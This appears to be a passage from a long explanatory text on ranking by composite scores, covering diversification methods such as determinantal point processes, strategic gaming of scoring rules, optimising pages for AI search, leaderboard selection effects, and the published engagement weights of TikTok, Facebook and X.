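In the video example, suppose that two videos have a similarity of 1 if they share a topic and 0 otherwise. For any λ between 0 and about 0.83, the second place goes to a B video. Every remaining video then repeats a topic already on the list, and they all get the same penalty because it depends on the closest match and ignores how many matches there are. A videos therefore take the other eight places, which makes nine A videos and one B video. A finer measure of similarity than topic would make the list more varied.

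The original tests showed little loss in quality, but they were tiny. Four of five students chose the method over ordinary ranking for a search task. Carbonell and Goldstein then used it to pick sentences for summaries in a test with about 20 relevant articles, and precision at λ = 0.7 and λ = 0.3 did not differ significantly from precision at λ = 1.

#### Determinantal point processes

A *determinantal point process* scores a whole set at once. It describes each item i by a quality score qᵢ and a list of numbers, φᵢ, that represents its content as an arrow of length 1. Similar items have arrows that point in similar directions. The chance of choosing a set S is proportional to a determinant, which works out as

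(product of all qᵢ² in S) × (volume spanned by the arrows in S)².

For two items with similarity s, this is q₁²q₂²(1 − s²). Two identical items have s = 1, so the expression is zero and they never appear together. If the A videos have a quality of 0.35, the B videos 0.15, and the two topics have nothing in common, a mixed pair is more likely than a pair of A videos once the similarity between the A videos exceeds about 0.90.

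The French government app pass Culture has measured a possible downside of this. The app gives people aged 15 to 20 credit to spend on books, cinema, theatre and other culture, partly to broaden their tastes. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day test with about 400,000 users. For each user, the app retrieved 1,000 promising items and used a determinantal point process to sample 60 of them. One version used personal quality scores, and another gave every item the same quality score.

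| | Without the method | Personal quality scores | Equal quality scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 0.54% | 0.34% | 0.29% |
| Novelty score (maximum 6.5) | 3.13 | 3.51 | 3.59 |
| Volume, relative to no method | 1 | 12 | 15.8 |

The novelty score gives points for recommendations from a category or type of venue that is new to the user. With personal quality scores, novelty rose by 12% and clicks fell by 37%. Without them, clicks fell by another 14% and novelty rose by only another 2%, so the personal quality scores seem worth keeping. The novelty score is itself decomposable because it rates each recommendation separately, and only the volume measures variety within the list.

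The loss of clicks could be acceptable for an app meant to broaden tastes. But both diversity figures describe what the app recommended, and the test doesn't show whether anybody booked a wider range of events. Ibrahim and colleagues plan to give quality more weight in future versions.

Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, reported the opposite result. Engagement rose substantially, in both the short and the long term, after YouTube re-ranked videos with a method of this type. YouTube's version always adds the item that raises the determinant most, whereas pass Culture samples at random. Ibrahim and colleagues chose random sampling partly because it collects data on a wider range of items, which should weaken the feedback loop. The two results suggest that the effect on engagement depends more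 on the implementation, and on how repetitive the original lists were, than on the mathematics.

#### Calibrated recommendations

Steck's remedy for the all-romance list is *calibration*, which means that the genres on a user's list should have about the same shares as in that user's history. Write h(g) for the share of genre g in the history and r(g) for its share of the list. The mismatch between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

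KL = Σ h(g) × log(h(g) / r(g)),

and the method looks for the list with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × (sum of the item scores) − λ × KL.

Here a higher λ puts more weight on calibration. Steck mixes 1% of the history into r(g), which avoids dividing by zero when a genre is missing. Checking every possible list would take too long, so the method adds one item at a time.

If the user's history matches the 70/30 split in the video example, a list of ten A videos has a divergence of 1.13. Replacing one with a B video lowers the divergence to 0.15, replacing two lowers it to 0.03, and replacing three lowers it to 0. Leaving a genre out therefore raises the divergence far more than under-representing it. With the hit chances as item scores, the best list of ten gains its first B video when λ passes 0.17, its second at 0.62 and its third at 0.88, which fits Steck's advice to set λ fairly high.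 The calibrated list has 17% fewer expected hits than the all-A list, and Steck accepts that calibration will usually reduce measured accuracy.

Unlike diversity, calibration never introduces a genre that is new to the user. Steck suggests mixing a small share of all genres into the target for users who might want to explore. This mixing is also useful because a user's history partly reflects what earlier recommendations offered, so a list that reproduces its proportions may also reproduce the narrowing caused by a feedback loop.

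#### Penalties for repetition

The simplest remedy is to lower an item's score each time a similar one has already appeared. Feeds can apply this to authors:

adjusted score = score × dᵏ,

where k is the number of posts by the same author already on the list and d is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that one author has posts with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, another author has a post with a score of 0.5, and d is 0.5. After the first author's best post takes the top place, the next one drops to 0.4, so the second author's post moves up from fourth place to second.

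The same rule solves the video example exactly when applied to topics instead of authors. With d = 0.5, the A videos count for 0.35, 0.175, 0.0875 and so on, and the B videos for 0.15, 0.075 and so on. These are the amounts that each video adds to the chance of at least one hit, so the rule selects six A videos and four B videos. The solution is exact because d equals the chance that a video on the wanted topic fails to satisfy the user. d should be lower if most videos on the topic would satisfy the user, and higher if few would.

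An author penalty only requires counting each author's posts, so it takes little compute to run on a large feed. However, it doesn't reduce repetition when ten authors post the same story, and it lowers the ranking of a prolific author even when the user wants to read all of that author's posts.

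## How people and companies adapt to a composite score

People whose posts or circumstances are scored often know roughly what raises the score and act on it, but weights, thresholds and re-ranking rules are usually designed as if the scored items were fixed. For example, an author who learns that a feed penalises repeated posts can open a second account. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites two examples from welfare programmes. In Indonesia, adding a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, so as to look poorer. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula for deciding who qualified for benefits, and the manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

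### Scoring as a game

*Strategic classification* treats scoring as a game with two moves. A decision-maker publishes a rule, and people then change their features, spending effort or money to get a better result. The rule's success depends on how well it works on the changed features, not on the data used to build it. Hardt and colleagues set out this framework in 2016, building on earlier work that included research on spam filtering.

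Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose credit score would naturally be 50 or more, and applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 10 points to get a loan. If the lender publishes a threshold of 50, everyone with a natural score of at least 40 gets a loan. If it publishes a threshold of 60, only people with a natural score of at least 50 can reach it, so the lender approves exactly the people it wanted. However, those with natural scores between 50 and 60 have to spend effort to get a loan they deserved anyway.

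Raising the threshold to offset inflated scores doesn't work if some applicants can inflate their scores more than others. Suppose the aim is to admit applicants with natural scores of at least 50. Half the applicants are skilled at raising their scores and can gain 20 points, while the rest can gain only 10. A threshold of 60 admits skilled applicants with natural scores as low as 40. A threshold of 70 keeps out skilled applicants with natural scores below 50 but also rejects unskilled applicants with natural scores between 50 and 60, so no single threshold sorts both groups correctly.

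Finding a good rule can be hard when there are many features. According to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a later version of the Björkegren paper, Hardt and colleagues proved that designing a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for large problems. They also gave an efficient method for certain kinds of cost functions.

People's response to a weighted sum is easier to work out. Suppose each extra point of score is worth 1 to a person, and changing a component by an amount d costs ½ × c × d². The person will then change the component by

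d = weight / c.

Doubling a component's weight doubles how much people manipulate it, and making it twice as hard to manipulate halves that amount. If manipulation is equally hard for everyone, all scores shift by the same amount and the order stays the same. Manipulation makes a ranking less accurate when some people find it easier than others, although it can improve accuracy if those people are the ones the decision-maker is looking for.

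### Gaming and improvement

Raising a component isn't always gaming. A student who studies for an exam gets a higher mark and also knows more. Kleinberg and Raghavan have analysed how a score's weights can encourage this kind of effort rather than effort that only raises the score.

In a hypothetical course, the grade combines homework, with weight w, and an exam, with weight 1 − w. An hour of studying adds 2 points to both marks. An hour of copying a friend's answers adds 5 points to the homework mark and nothing to the exam mark. Studying therefore adds 2 points to the grade whatever the weights are, while copying adds 5w, so copying raises the grade more when homework counts for more than 40% of it. Homework may measure what students know better than the exam does if nobody copies, but the teacher may still need to give it less weight than the exam to encourage students to study instead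 of copying.

A designer can avoid some gaming by using only components that cause the goal, so that people can raise their scores only by advancing it. This means giving up many useful predictors. Phone use may help a lender predict whether somebody will repay a loan, but making more calls does not make anyone more likely to repay.

Gaming can be hard to tell from improvement. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania that Björkegren and colleagues cite, one of the five most common reasons for saving money in a digital account was to qualify for a larger loan. A person who builds up savings for this reason may become a safer borrower, while another may move money in before applying and take it out afterwards. Similarly, someone on X who ends a post with a question to attract replies may also start a good discussion.

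### Weights for a feed whose producers respond

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, analyse a similar game on a feed. Two producers compete for the top place in one user's feed, and one of them has the item that the user would value more on reflection. The platform predicts several behaviours for each item, such as clicks and likes, and puts the item with the higher weighted sum first. The prediction of behaviour j for producer i's item is

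yⱼ(i) = v(i) + bⱼ(i) + ξⱼ(i) + eⱼ(i).

Here v is the item's true value to the user, and bⱼ is any bias that makes the user more or less likely to respond to the item with that behaviour. The prediction error, ξⱼ, follows a normal distribution, and eⱼ is the effect of the producer's manipulation, such as a misleading headline that attracts clicks. Each behaviour has three properties:

- *Value-faithfulness*, VFⱼ, is how much higher the expected prediction is for the better item than for the worse one, before any manipulation.
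- *Noise*, σⱼ², is the variance of the prediction error. It tends to be larger for behaviours with little past data.
- *Manipulation cost*, aⱼ, determines what a producer pays to raise the prediction. Raising it by eⱼ costs ½aⱼeⱼ². Milli and colleagues call a behaviour with a high cost *strategy-robust*.

The top place is worth 1 to a producer. The user's utility is the probability that the better item comes first.

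Without manipulation, the better item's expected lead is the sum of the terms wⱼVFⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight on behaviour j. The noise in that lead has a variance of twice the sum of the terms wⱼ²σⱼ². The probability that the better item comes first is therefore

Φ( Σ wⱼVFⱼ / √(2 Σ wⱼ²σⱼ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is highest when each weight is proportional to VFⱼ / σⱼ². The best weights for the user thus favour behaviours that are faithful to value and easy to predict.

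When producers can manipulate their items, each keeps adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains. In equilibrium, the effort that both producers put into behaviour j is

eⱼ = f × wⱼ / aⱼ.

The factor f is how much one extra point of score changes a producer's chance of coming first. It is the same for every behaviour, so the effort a producer puts into each behaviour is proportional to that behaviour's weight divided by its cost, as in the simpler game.

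Suppose the platform predicts only clicks and likes.

| | Clicks | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| Value-faithfulness | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Noise variance | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Relative manipulation cost | 1 | 4 |
| Faithfulness / variance | 20 | 10 |
| Best weight for the user | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Weight / cost | 0.67 | 0.083 |

A like is twice as faithful a signal as a click, but predictions of likes have four times the variance, so clicks get twice the weight. Clicks also attract eight times as much gaming effort, because they have twice the weight and cost a quarter as much to fake.

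#### Why the producers lose and the user does not

The gaming makes no difference to the user in this model. An extra point of score raises one producer's chance of the top place by as much as it lowers the other's, and both have the same costs, so they make the same effort and the effects cancel out. The better item still comes first 97.7% of the time. The effort is wasted, but neither producer can stop without giving the other an advantage.

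The best weights for the producers are those that discourage this waste, and they can differ from the best weights for the user. In the example, the trade-off looks like this:

| Weight on clicks | Weight on likes | Better item comes first | Producers' gaming cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 97.7% | 100 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 97.1% | 70 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 95.3% | 64 |

The last row is close to the best that the producers can get. Equal weights would reduce their wasted cost by 30%, while lowering the user's chance of seeing the better item first by only about half a percentage point. A platform that cares about both producers and users would probably prefer equal weights.

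Producers also do better, under the weights that suit them best, when behaviours reflect value more closely or are harder to manipulate. Their incentive to game the score is strongest when predictions are moderately noisy. If predictions are very noisy, the ranking depends mostly on luck and manipulation is hardly worth the effort. If they are very precise, the better item is so far ahead that a little manipulation won't change the order.

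The result that users lose nothing depends on several assumptions. One is that both producers have the same costs, but on a real feed a large publisher can test dozens of headlines and a small one can't. Another is that manipulation doesn't affect the user directly, but a misleading headline wastes a reader's time even if the better article is still on top. The value of each item is also assumed to be fixed. Milli and colleagues point out that the result would not hold if effort could improve the content, and that a platform might then want to encourage that effort.

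The equilibrium also requires the cost of manipulation to be high enough. The paper's proof misses this condition because it applies the better producer's second-order condition to both producers. If the costs in the example are 1 and 4 and the top place is worth 1, matching the other producer's effort would cost the weaker producer 0.039 for a 2.3% chance of the top place. The weaker producer would do better to make no effort, so the two efforts would no longer cancel out. If the costs are instead 10 and 40, with the same weights and eight-to-one ratio, matching costs only 0.004 and the equilibrium holds.

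#### A test on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues tested their weights for users on data about roughly 70 million links shared on Facebook. They ranked links from 2017 with at least 100,000 views in a month, using the six reactions then available: like, love, haha, wow, sorry and angry. To measure value, they assumed that a "love" shows that the user valued the link, and they scored each of the other reactions by its correlation with "love".

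The researchers compared three sets of weights. One set followed their formula and gave most weight to "love" and "wow". Another ignored noise and gave most weight to "love" and "like". The last was Facebook's own, under which each of the other reactions counted five times as much as a like. The formula's weights, estimated each month and applied to the next month's links, produced the highest total value. The top links under these weights also contained less misinformation, according to Facebook's fact-checkers, and came from sites that experts rated more highly.

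The gain in value over Facebook's weights is not surprising, because the researchers' definition of value uses the same reactions and treats "love" as the standard. The results on misinformation and site quality are more persuasive, since neither was used to set the weights. However, no user saw the new rankings, so publishers could not respond to them and the test could not measure gaming.

### Scores that anticipate gaming

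Many companies respond to gaming by keeping their rules secret and retraining their models regularly. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of *performative prediction*, which covers any prediction that changes the data it is meant to predict. For example, a forecast of a severe flu season may lead people to take precautions, which makes the season milder. Strategic classification is the special case where the data change because people want a better result. Part of the theory concerns when repeated retraining can deal with the change.

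Björkegren and colleagues show in a simulation that retraining can work poorly. One of three behaviours was by far the best predictor but the easiest to manipulate. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.27 on people who had not yet responded to the rule, and 3,961 on the same people once they had. Retraining on all the accumulated data reduced the error to 626 after one round, 4.4 after three and 1.96 after a thousand. When each round used only the latest data, the weight on the most easily manipulated behaviour kept switching between high and low and never settled. The researchers chose this example to show how standard methods can fail, so it isn't typical.

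Their alternative is to measure how much people would change each behaviour and to choose the weights with that response in mind. A case with one component shows why this helps. Suppose the goal equals a person's natural behaviour, which has a variance of 1 across the population, and the score is w times the observed behaviour, plus a constant. People raise the behaviour by w times their own ease of gaming, which also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the goal. With the best constant, the average squared error is

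(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the error from giving the behaviour too little weight, and the second is the error from differences in gaming. Ordinary regression would choose w = 1, which gives no error when nobody games. Once people respond to that weight, the error rises to 1, which is no better than giving everyone the same score. A weight of 0.59 reduces the error to 0.29. With several components, the same calculation also moves weight from those that are easy to manipulate to those that are harder.

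#### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tried this method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, where lenders often base credit limits on how people use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid people according to their phone use. To measure the cost of manipulating dozens of behaviours, they first made offers such as 3 shillings for each text message sent in the evening. They then offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to participants whose phone use led the app to predict that they had a high income. Other offers rewarded people for appearing intelligent or active.

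The app used either a standard rule or one that allowed for manipulation, and each rule had up to three components. Some participants knew only what the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the formula, along with sliders that showed how much they would earn for different behaviour. The 2020 version of the paper gives these rules for guessing income:

| Component | Manipulation cost | Weight in the standard rule | Weight in the robust rule |
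|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.591 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.058 | 0 | −0.121 |

The weights are in US cents per action. The costs imply that a payment of one cent per action would lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week but make fewer than two more calls. The robust rule therefore keeps most of the weight on calls and cuts the weight on texts sent by nearly three quarters. Manipulation damages accuracy because participants differ in how easily they can manipulate their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

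When asked to act like high earners, people who did not know the formula tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, although the formula rewarded the opposite. Those who saw the formula changed their behaviour in the direction it rewarded. Both patterns were statistically weak.

According to the 2025 version, publishing the formula made the standard rule perform 23% worse across all the targets (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the robust rule 9.3% worse (standard error 4.2 points). The robust rule's advantage is therefore fairly clear, but its size is uncertain. In the 2020 results, the robust rule was also slightly more accurate when the formula was secret, so using it need not reduce accuracy even if the formula stays secret.

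The experiment provides unusually direct evidence because real people responded to real payments. But phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so neither rule would identify high earners well. The experiment shows that a designer can make a score harder to game, but that alone doesn't make the score good. The method also leaves out behaviour that changes what the score is meant to measure, such as studying for an exam, although the researchers think it could be extended to cover this.

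Few organisations could afford to measure manipulation costs with an experiment that pays people to game each component. The 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* examines a cheaper option, asking people in a survey how they would respond. The researchers' model predicts that a published income rule would have an error of $3.88 with standard weights, $3.64 with weights based on the survey and $3.59 with weights based on the experiment, so the survey would provide about four fifths of the experiment's benefit. For the rule that predicts intelligence, the survey would provide no benefit, and even weights based on the experiment would barely reduce the error.

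### Writing for search engines and AI models

Web search engines of the mid-1990s, such as AltaVista, seem to have ranked pages largely by how well their words matched the query. Site owners responded by filling pages with popular search terms, sometimes in hidden text. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes, 2024) describes this as adversarial Goodhart. In the late 1990s Google began to rely heavily on links from other sites, giving more weight to links from important pages. This made manipulation harder, because site owners can't change other people's pages as easily as their own. The incentive remained, and companies still spend many millions of dollars a year to improve their positions in search results.

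Producers now also write for AI models that search the web and answer questions directly, which is called *generative engine optimisation*. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early research. In 2024, Aggarwal and colleagues showed that adding statistics, quotations and citations to a page could substantially change its visibility in AI answers, and Kumar and Lakkaraju showed that rewording a product description could change which products a model recommended. Newer methods automatically infer a model's preferences and rewrite pages to match. Most of this research considers one page at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when many producers do this repeatedly.

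#### Twenty rounds of rewriting

Gao and colleagues simulated that process for documents in six domains: retail, video games, books, web pages, news and debate. Each domain had 20 queries with five to ten competing documents per query. Every round had these steps:

1. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ranked the documents for each query.
2. A simple statistical model compared the top 10% with the rest on 25 features, such as length, readability and number of citations, and picked the five that best predicted success.
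3. Another AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, rewrote about 29% of the other documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average. Its instructions were to keep the factual claims and invent nothing.

A third AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness at the start and after every five rounds. Its ratings correlated at 0.58 with those of human judges. The ranking was a reasonable stand-in for visibility. When the ranking model wrote answers with citations, a cited document had ranked above an uncited one about 85% of the time.

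The researchers measured how closely each document matched the winners' profile and correlated this with the document's quality. After 20 rounds the correlation was still positive in all six domains, but it had fallen in every one. The fall ranged from 0.018 for books to 0.107 for web pages and averaged 0.068. Matching the profile had therefore become a worse guide to quality, as Goodhart's law would predict, even though the ranking model never changed.

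To check whether rewriting alone could explain this, Gao and colleagues repeated the simulation in three domains with randomly chosen features as targets.

| | Retail | Debate | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in correlation, winners' features | −0.047 | −0.065 | −0.104 |
| Change in correlation, random features | +0.001 | +0.014 | −0.036 |

The correlation fell more when the rewriting followed the ranking than when it was random, which supports the researchers' explanation. The comparison is cleanest for retail, where both versions started with a correlation of about 0.1. In the debate domain, the random version started at only 0.009, so it had little room to fall. In news, random rewriting produced a fall about a third as large.

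The practical effect was small. The correlation was weak to begin with, at 0.16 for news and about 0.1 for retail and debate, so the winners' profile was never a good guide to quality. Average quality hardly changed in several domains and rose in retail. The documents also didn't become much more alike, although CHASE stands for "Content Homogenization under rAnking Signal Exploitation". On a scale where 1 means identical content, average similarity fell from 0.731 to 0.720 in retail and rose from 0.626 to 0.628 in debate.

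The simulation's design may partly explain why so little changed. The rewriting model targeted only five features each round, and the simulation rejected any rewrite that changed a document's length by more than half. Real producers have more freedom, and some would invent facts if it helped. But they get much less reliable information about what works than the simulated ones did, and a real search company might change its ranking model in response. The simulation therefore can't show how large the effect is on actual AI search.

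### Competing for places on AI leaderboards

AI companies are producers when a leaderboard ranks their models. Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, shows users two anonymous answers to a question, and users vote for the better one. It combines millions of votes into a single score for each model, adjusted for the strength of the models it was compared with. A high rank brings publicity, so companies have a strong incentive to do well.

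*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the leaderboard let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best-scoring of several versions raises scores even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each version's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 27 identical versions will then score about 20 points too high on average, while a company that submits a single version gets no such advantage. New votes on the winning version would lower its score, just as a second judge would probably give the top manuscript in the literary prize a lower mark. If the versions really differ, choosing the best is ordinary product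 development and part of the higher score is deserved, but only as a measure of what Arena users like, which may not be what the model's customers need. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the company offered to the public.

They also found that companies had unequal access to data from the site. Google and OpenAI each received around 20% of it, while 83 open-weight models (those that anyone can download) received 30% between them. In an experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers regard this as overfitting to the leaderboard. That may be right, but training on real users' questions could also make a model more helpful to those users, and a test on questions from the same site can't distinguish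 overfitting from that kind of improvement.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, and the study began because they suspected that the site was showing one of those models too rarely. They disclose this, and they credit the operators with running a valuable service under heavy demand. They raised the matter with the operators in November 2024, and the next month the operators published a policy committing them to show models at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues report that they still saw differences after that.

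Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out a model before its release. They recommend that the leaderboard limit each company to a fixed number of private versions at a time, perhaps three, and permanently publish the score of every version submitted. Readers could then at least see whether a model's result came from one attempt or was the best of 27.

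## Engagement scores on social media feeds

Social media feeds are the best-documented large systems that rank by a composite score. Leaked documents and published code show the components of the scores and some of the weights. Outside researchers have also recorded what users' feeds contained and asked those users whether they wanted to see it.

### Leaked formulas from TikTok and Facebook

In December 2021 Ben Smith of *The New York Times* described an internal document that explained TikTok's ranking of videos to its employees. It contained a simplified formula:

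score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play).

Here P is a predicted probability, E is the expected viewing time and V is a weight. The article gave no values for the weights, so outsiders learned what TikTok predicted but not how many seconds of viewing counted as much as a comment.

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", to encourage conversation between friends and family over passive viewing. According to internal documents reported by *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30. Some producers changed what they posted, which is consistent with the theory of producer effort. Facebook's researchers recorded one Polish political party's estimate that the new ranking had led it to increase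 the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%.

Facebook's feed ranking initially gave an "angry" reaction the same weight as a "love" reaction. *The Washington Post* reported in 2021 that Facebook's data scientists had found by 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. Facebook had already cut the weight of every emoji reaction to that of four likes in 2018. In September 2020 it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two likes each. Its data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and were just as active as before.

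If those findings are right, Facebook's old weights were not on the Pareto front, because the company could improve what people saw without losing any activity. But Facebook changed other signals at around the same time, and the newspaper gave no effect sizes, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from changing the weight of the angry reaction. Those weights are no longer current. Meta, Facebook's owner, says in *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* (updated June 2026) that its models and their inputs change frequently.

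### The weights X has published

Twitter, now X, released its ranking code in March 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called this the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. Twitter kept the weights in a separate file because it changed them so often. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, noted that a like initially counted half as much as a retweet and a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, or 54 likes. Twitter later halved the weight of a reply to 13.5 retweets, or 27 likes.

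In January 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to publish the current code and update it every four weeks. The first release came on 20 January (PPC Land, 2026). It showed that X still used a weighted sum, but it did not include the weights. An update in May added a version of the system that outsiders could run, according to the release notes in *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). X published the weights on 13 August (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*).

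The table takes the August weights from Social Media Today and the early December figures from people who track each release of the code. The December figures are less certain. The one for an ordinary reply is inferred from the weight for mutual followers, which had not changed.

| Predicted action | Weight in August | Value in likes | Weight in early December | Value in likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
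| Like | 0.5 | 1 | 0.708 | 1 |
| Reply | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follower | 20 | 40 | 20 | 28 |
| Share by direct message | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 | 40 | 20 | 28 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −86 | −55.72 | −79 |
| Report | −234 | −468 | −234 | −331 |

Suppose that in August the model's estimate of the chance that a user would tap "not interested" on a post rose from 1% to 2%. The post's score would fall by 0.43. To offset this, the predicted chance of a reply would have to rise by 8.6 percentage points, the chance of a copied link by 2.2 percentage points, or the chance of a like by 86 percentage points.

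Between August and December, the penalty for "not interested" grew by 29%, while the weight on a like grew by 42%. A "not interested" prediction therefore offset fewer likes in December than in August, although it offset more copied links (2.8 instead of 2.2). The larger penalty alone does not show that X became stricter overall.

These weights apply to predictions about one user. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the August code, corrects a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes. The formula uses the chance that this user will like or report the post, not the number of likes or reports it has already received, and the chance of a report is usually tiny.

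According to a comment in the code, the weights also allow for how common each action is. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a typical post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, then under the August weights likes contribute 0.025 points and copied links contribute 0.020. On average, the two therefore affect the score about equally, although the weight for copying a link is 40 times the weight for a like.

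#### Adjustments after the sum

The August code predicts about 60 actions and other responses for each post, including how many seconds the user will spend on it. In 2023, Narayanan was glad to find no sign of a prediction of time spent, because using one would favour posts that people can't help staring at. The 2026 weight on this prediction is small, at 0.004 per second, so an extra 12.5 predicted seconds raises a post's score by the same amount as a 10-percentage-point increase in the predicted chance of a like.

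X then changes the total in several ways, which JOPR describes:

- The author's best post keeps its full score, and later ones keep 62.5%, 43.75%, 34% and so on, down to a minimum of 25%. These figures fit 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, which is the author penalty with d = 0.5 and a floor added.
- Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. So do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow.
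- One post with few views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, can move up to around the fifteenth place.
- A determinantal point process selects a varied set from roughly the top 150 posts.

X therefore already uses several of the remedies for repetitive lists. But the code can't show how well they work or whether the feed gives users what they want. As Narayanan pointed out in 2023, that depends on the trained models and how people respond to them, neither of which is in the code.

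### Stated values and amplified values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X's feed with what users said they valued. In September and October 2024, 715 US users installed a browser extension that collected their ranked "For You" feed and a feed of posts from the accounts they followed. They also rated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and dominance. A language model labelled the values each post expressed.

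The researchers then estimated how much expressing each value raised or lowered a post's chance of being amplified in the "For You" feed. They considered only posts from followed accounts, so the results don't cover recommended posts from other accounts. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

Participants' own values correlated at 0.302 with the values in posts from the accounts they followed, but at −0.150 with the values that the algorithm amplified. The algorithm tended to favour posts about tradition, security and following rules over posts about caring for others or protecting nature.

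| Rank correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

A second study by the same team found a similar figure for Democrats (−0.199) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.037). The evidence that the feed goes against Democrats' values is therefore stronger than the evidence that it goes against everybody's.

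Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the gap. People sometimes reply to argue, but X treats the reply as a sign of interest and shows them more posts of the same kind. Replies made up only 6.8% of the participants' engagement but had a large weight. If the rest had all been likes, and X's predictions matched people's behaviour on average, replies would have supplied about 66% of the positive score under the 2023 weights, when one reply counted as much as 27 likes. Under the August 2026 weights, when one reply counted as much as 10 likes, they would supply about 42%.

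The direct evidence about replies is limited. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and the 6.8% that were replies amount to only about 65. Splitting these between Democrats and Republicans leaves very few for each estimate.

The study was also observational, as Epstein told 404 Media for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The researchers recorded what X's system did but did not change the weights for some users to compare them with others. They therefore measured the combined effect of X's predictions, weights and later adjustments. A heavy weight on replies could produce this pattern, but so could a model that learned mostly from other people's behaviour on a platform with many right-wing posts. Epstein and colleagues say the reply explanation still needs a causal test. One such test would be to lower the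 weight on replies for a random group of users and check whether the values in their feeds changed.

The amplification estimates also seem to describe the algorithm's general tendencies, not a separate pattern for each user. If so, a negative correlation means that the feed tends to favour values that participants ranked low. It doesn't show that X identified what each person disliked and showed them more of it.

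Some accounts of the study claimed more than its data supported. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reported that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. But likes and reposts, which made up about 93% of the recorded engagement, went mostly to posts that matched people's values. The proposed fault is that X gives too much weight to a rare action that people take for mixed reasons.

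### X's answer

X made no formal response, but Nikita Bier replied on the platform on 18 August. He had stepped down as head of product on 5 August and stayed on as an adviser, according to Engadget's *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining* (2026). Bier agreed that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that attract attention by making people angry, but said this was no longer true. He wrote that in July X had given the reply prediction "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

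The change in the August code is smaller than "15x" suggests. According to JOPR, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when a mutual follower writes an original post, quadrupling it. In the following invented example, which uses the August weights, the user follows both authors, but only one of them, a friend, follows back.

| | Friend's post | Provocative post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.20 | 0.05 |
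| Chance of a reply | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Chance of "not interested" | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Score without the boost | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Score with the boost | 0.46 | 0.30 |

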